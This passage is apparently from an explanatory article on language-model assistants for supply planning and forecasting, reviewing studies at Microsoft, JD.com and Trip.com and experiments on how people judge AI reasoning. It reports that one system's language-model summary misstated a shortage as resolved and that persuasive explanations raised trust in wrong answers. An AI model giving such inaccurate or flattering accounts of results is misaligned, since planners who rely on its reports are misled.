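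Neither more accurate predictions nor an explanation from Google would settle this kind of doubt. The buyer is in a similar position to the independent car-parts shop owners who saw the retailer's model as a way to sell them more parts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also sells the advertising that its automated Advantage+ campaigns buy. Forrester's *Meta’s Recent Shops Ads Controversy Reinforces The Need For Transparency* uses a dispute over one of Meta's advertising products to argue for more transparent measurement.

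Critics can also have a commercial interest. In AdNews' *Advertisers want outcomes, not black boxes*, an executive at Quantcast, which sells rival advertising software, says that marketers ultimately want conversions they wouldn't otherwise have had, and need to keep "one hand on the wheel". Buyers who switched to Quantcast would need to test its ads in the same way, preferably against their own sales records.

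## Language-model assistants for supply planners

Planners in Microsoft's cloud business can type questions to an assistant, whereas an advertising buyer whose costs rise has to look for the cause in whatever reports Google provides. The assistant uses a large language model, which is software that learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions and write computer code.

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft plans the supply of servers to its data centres. Three of the paper's four authors work for Microsoft. The company's business groups request the hardware they need over the next year or so, and these requests make up the demand plan. An optimiser, software that searches for the cheapest plan within set limits, then decides which supplier's servers go to which data centre and when. Planners check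 the results but often aren't experts in optimisation, so they used to ask the engineers who had built the optimiser. Settling one issue could take several rounds of questions over several days.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a planner asks what would happen if Microsoft stopped using supplier A. The language model writes code that makes a small change to the optimiser's mathematical model. The optimiser solves the changed problem to get the answer, and the language model puts it into sentences. To help the language model write correct code, the system gives it examples of similar questions with the right code. The system doesn't need to send any of the company's data to the language model.

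In an invented example, Dublin and Madrid each need 50 clusters, which are sets of servers that Microsoft installs together. Supplier A can provide 60 clusters at a shipping cost of $10,000 each, B can provide 50 at $12,000, and C can provide 80 at $15,000. The optimiser chooses quantities a, b and c to minimise the cost in thousands of dollars,

10a + 12b + 15c,

with a + b + c = 100 and no supplier above its capacity.

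| Change to the model | From A | From B | From C | Total cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0 | $1,080,000 | – |
| Nothing from A | 0 | 50 | 50 | $1,350,000 | $270,000 |
| Nothing from A to Dublin | 50 | 50 | 0 | $1,100,000 | $20,000 |

If the language model misreads the question and excludes supplier A only from Dublin, the optimiser will correctly solve the wrong problem. The planner will get an answer of $20,000, which looks just as precise as the correct answer of $270,000. But if the screen shows "supplier A excluded from Dublin" with the answer, the planner can spot the mistake without reading any code.

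The same method can answer some "why" questions. If a planner asks why a cluster is coming from B, the system can force it to come from A and compare the total costs. If the total is higher, the planner has a reason that comes from the calculation.

Microsoft uses a second tool to explain changes between two versions of the demand plan. It writes an email that lists the changes, who made each one and what led to it. For example, a region may need fewer servers because a new generation of hardware is more efficient, or because a customer has reduced its requirements. The email also points out possible errors.

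An error can enter at any step. The right-hand column lists what a planner would need to see to catch it, though Microsoft's screen may not show this information.

| Step | What can go wrong | What would help the planner |
|---|---|---|
| The planner asks a question | "Can we use this factory better?" could refer to cost or output | The question restated in exact terms |
| The language model writes code or a database query | It excludes a supplier from one region instead of all | A plain list of the limits and dates it changed |
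| The optimiser or database calculates the result | A supplier's capacity is out of date | The most important inputs, with their dates |
| The language model explains the result | It misquotes a figure or adds a reason that nothing in the calculation supports | The original figures next to the explanation |

### What the time savings leave out

Analysing the changes to a demand plan used to take planners about a week and now takes minutes. Simchi-Levi and colleagues also report that the question-answering assistant saved planners an estimated 23% of the time they spent investigating fulfilment decisions. One planner was glad to no longer have to file several tickets with the engineering team.

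These figures measure speed, not whether Microsoft's plans became cheaper or its servers arrived closer to the right date. Faster answers could well improve decisions, because a planner who waits days for each answer will probably compare only a few alternatives. But the engineers also served as a check, since one of them might have asked whether the planner meant Dublin or every region. A randomised trial could show the net effect on costs and delays.

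In tests with GPT-4, the assistant was about 90% accurate. At that rate, if errors are unrelated, a planner who asks ten questions has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The real error rate may be lower, since some test questions were deliberately awkward and Microsoft initially limited the assistant to the most common kinds of question. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and current models write code much better. Some errors are more serious than others. Code that fails to run wastes a few minutes, while the $20,000 answer could lead Microsoft to drop a supplier at a cost of $270,000.

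### Retail stock and simulated supply chains

*Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a similar system for an American retailer whose goods take 14 to 20 weeks to arrive from overseas. To prevent shortages in the meantime, the retailer moves stock between regional distribution centres. An optimiser chooses the transfers, and language models interpret planners' requests, change settings and write explanations for different readers. An analyst might get details of individual products, and an executive a summary by region.

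Venkatachalam tested one scenario, deliberately creating shortages at one of five centres. The optimiser moved 294 units there over six weeks, for a calculated saving of $394,734, or about $1,343 a unit. Most of that saving depends on the penalty set in the model for unmet demand. The optimiser would have found the same transfers without a language model. Venkatachalam reports no test of whether planners understood the plan better or made better decisions.

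The explanation shows why planners need the original figures. According to the language model's summary, the transfers brought projected stock at the short centre back above zero. But projected stock there had fallen to −1,141 units by week 38, and adding the 294 transferred units would still leave a shortage of 847. Other deliveries or a different grouping of products could explain the difference, but the summary mentions neither. The model's instructions also limited reported savings to cases where costs had fallen, so the total could leave out a week in which a transfer raised costs.

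The Chinese retailer JD.com lets planners explore alternatives without a language model. He, Pan and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for JD.com, describe the platform in *SPORD*. It simulates possible delivery routes and stock plans, calculates the cost and service level of each, and then uses an optimiser to select the best combination. Managers had been reluctant to approve expensive changes without seeing how the plan would cope with surprises. They can now test a surprise, such as a 20% jump in demand in one region, and compare the new plan with similar alternatives.

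He et al. checked the simulation by replaying past operations. With only the standard ordering rules, it reproduced daily stock levels with 51% accuracy. Adding data on stock already in transit raised this to 54%, and adding manually entered orders raised it to 81%. With all the recorded data, it reached 99.7%. This shows that the simulation can reproduce what happened when it has a record of what people did. It is weaker evidence that the simulation can predict the results of a network JD.com has never tried.

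JD.com has used the platform since 2025. The share of orders it sends from another region fell from 6.1% to 4.9%, and the company credits better stock placement with savings of over $73 million a year. There was no control group, so other changes may have contributed. He et al. suggest that language models could later propose plans, such as merging three regional warehouses, and the simulation could estimate what they would cost. They warn that language models without such a check often produce plans that sound plausible but can't work.

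### Language models that adjust forecasts

Some newer systems let a language model change a forecast directly, much as human planners do. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the travel company Trip.com. A conventional forecasting model first predicts daily ticket sales. The language model then looks up holidays, past sales and notes on its earlier mistakes, and adjusts the forecast.

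The assistant can adjust the forecast only through four actions. It can copy the original forecast into an editable column, change the figures for a range of dates (for example, by multiplying them by 0.6), replace the figures for particular days, or apply a list of such changes. It must give evidence and a confidence level for each change, and the software prevents it from altering past sales or the original forecast.

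Liao and colleagues tested the system on one Chinese air route. The table shows average percentage errors, including those of Prophet, a standard forecasting program that had the holiday dates.

| Forecast | Original forecast | Prophet | After the language model's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 days around Spring Festival | 131% | 83% | 22% |
| Spring Festival holiday only | 263% | 156% | 33% |
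| 126 days, from New Year to early May | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Qingming holiday, within the 126 days | 53% | 31% | 29% |

For Spring Festival, the language model found the sales from the same lunar holiday in 2025 and used them in place of the forecast. This was sensible, but a simple rule that copied the previous year's holiday sales might have done almost as well, and Liao and colleagues didn't compare the two. Over the 126 days, the system was no better than Prophet when Liao and colleagues measured errors in tickets instead of percentages.

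The notes on earlier mistakes raised the error from 12.4% to 13.2% in one week and cut it from 8.0% to 5.2% in the next. Two weeks are too few to show whether the notes help.

A forecast error is hard to learn from when several things happened at once. Suppose a shop forecasts sales of 100 units and sells 130 during a promotion on a rainy day. The promotion might have added 40 and the rain removed 10, or the promotion might have added 30 and the rain done nothing. Both explanations fit, but the first implies sales of 140 for the same promotion on a dry day, and the second implies 130.

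*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) tries to deal with this by having a language model label each factor's effect before it changes the forecast. The labels run from "−−" for a strong reduction to "++" for a strong increase. Once the real figures arrive, the model generates four alternative sets of labels. The system finds the set that would have led to the best adjustment and, if that adjustment beats the original forecast, keeps the set as an example for later forecasts.

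The system improved on the original forecasts in all seven main datasets, but simpler versions sometimes made the forecasts worse. The table shows the results for daily shop sales.

| Version | Change in average error from the original forecast |
|---|---|
| Adjusts without labels or past examples | −5% |
| Adds labels | +6% |
| Adds labels and its own past decisions that had helped | +24% |
| Full system, with reconsidered labels | −9% |

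Saving the decisions that had worked made the forecasts much worse, perhaps because the language model had sometimes reached a good number for the wrong reason. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that even the labels the full system keeps may not reflect the factors' true effects. A language model also isn't always the best way to use such information. On two sets of electricity prices, a conventional model given the same factors directly did better than JudgeCast, as long as the data had the right timing.

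### What is left for the planner to inspect

Trip.com's system gives planners the original forecast, the revised one and a log of every change. The log shows, for example, that the language model changed the forecast for only the last day of the three-day Qingming holiday. A company with such records can calculate forecast value added for each change.

The log's record of which numbers changed deserves more trust than the reasons it gives. The software records the changes, but the language model writes the reasons, and these may not be what led it to make the changes. The system's instructions set the confidence level at 0.9 when two strong pieces of evidence agree, 0.7 for one, and 0.3 when the only evidence is an instruction from the user. Planners could easily misread a level of 0.7 as meaning that 70% of such changes help.

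The system's instructions rank what a user says below past results and historical patterns, which is a problem if the planner has private information. For example, a planner may have just learned that an airline will cancel half its flights next week, which last year's sales can't reflect. The ranking offers some protection against optimistic guesses, but it also gives less weight to confirmed news. A better system would ask the user where the news came from. Liao and colleagues suggest asking users to approve changes with a large impact, but they haven't tested this.

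### Whether displayed reasoning helps

Many language models can show the steps that supposedly led to an answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether people can use these steps to find mistakes. They recruited 50 participants through university classes and showed them reasoning in six formats for problems in arithmetic, general knowledge or logic. They had inserted a mistake into some examples. A participant who reported a mistake where there was none raised a false alarm.

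| Format | Share who preferred it overall | False alarms | Mistakes located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Steps behind the most common of several answers | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

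Participants liked the plan format best, but it was one of the worst for finding mistakes. Plain steps were the best. The sample was small, and each participant checked each format for mistakes only once. Most of the rates probably come from about 25 judgments each, since 2 false alarms in 26 would give 7.7% and 5 in 24 would give 20.8%. The difference between those two false-alarm rates could easily be due to chance. The gap between locating 95.5% and 52.2% of mistakes is less likely to be due to chance. But clear steps, like a visible formula, won't show a planner that an input, such as a supplier's capacity, is out of date.

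*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 559 people answered ten logic questions like those in American law-school admission tests, with help from an AI that answered five of the ten correctly. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning before deciding whether to reveal the answer.

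| What participants saw | Correct answers | Their own estimate | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Answer and summary | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full reasoning, then the answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The summary raised trust without improving people's answers. The group shown the full reasoning did worse, but the extra detail may not have been the cause, because the reasoning it saw came from a different AI model and the answer was behind a button. Every group greatly overestimated its score.

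Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking people for their own reasoning before showing them the AI's. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't support it well, because the group that did worst was the one given the button, which was designed to make people form a tentative answer first.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports an experiment in which over 200 participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as correct ones. The most misleading explanations imitated experts, using a neutral tone and evidence such as citations or statistics. Tapestry's allocators had to invent their own explanations to justify correcting a simple formula, but a language model can supply a convincing explanation for almost any number.

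### When a recommendation survives rewording

Sometimes a planner asks for a judgment that no optimiser can check, such as which of two suppliers would be the better partner for a new product. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose four tests of how far to rely on the answer. They ask whether the recommendation stays the same when the user:

1. repeats the question
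2. rewords it or swaps the order of the options
3. adds detail, for example that the first order is urgent
4. widens the question, for example to other products of the same kind

A recommendation that changes in either of the first two tests has no support. If it fails only when the user adds detail, it holds for some versions of the case, so the planner should find out which version applies. If it fails only when the question gets wider, it is supported for this case but not as a general rule.

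Vardi and Sedoc compared the test results with the choices of people who judged the same questions independently. For six of the seven language models they tested, recommendations that passed more tests agreed significantly more with people's choices. The tests also provided information that the models' stated confidence didn't. But neither consistency nor agreement proves that a recommendation is right. For example, a model with an outdated price list could recommend the wrong supplier every time.

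A company could use the first two tests on an assistant like Microsoft's. If two wordings of the question about supplier A produce answers of $20,000 and $270,000, the planner knows at least one is wrong. Running the optimiser twice would take longer, so doing so makes most sense for expensive decisions.

### How an assistant should respond

A good answer about supplier A could read: "Excluding supplier A from both data centres would raise shipping costs by $270,000. This estimate uses supplier capacities from Monday. If supplier C can provide only 40 clusters, the plan will be 10 clusters short. I did not check delivery dates." The planner can see how the assistant interpreted the question, which data it used and what could change the result.

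Researchers have tested some of this behaviour with users, but not in supply planning. Lim and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and others on the effects of explanations, sources and phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". In one experiment, explanations could increase people's reliance on wrong answers.

| Behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Show sources and assumptions | Kim and others tested sources with users. Fan and colleagues found that citations can make wrong answers convincing, so planners need to be able to open the source |
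| State uncertainty | Kim and others tested cautious wording with users. The confidence levels at Trip.com have had no published test of whether they match actual accuracy |
| State what it did not calculate | None of these studies tested it |
| Record an override without arguing | Liao and colleagues recorded a language model's changes, but none of these studies tested the recording of planners' overrides |

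The last behaviour needs limits. If a planner excludes supplier A because its factory has closed, but the company received a delivery from that factory this morning, the assistant should point out the conflict. It should also show the $270,000 cost once, then save the original recommendation, the planner's choice, the reason and a date to review the decision. If it produced a new argument after every refusal, a planner with sound private information might give in just because the assistant kept arguing.
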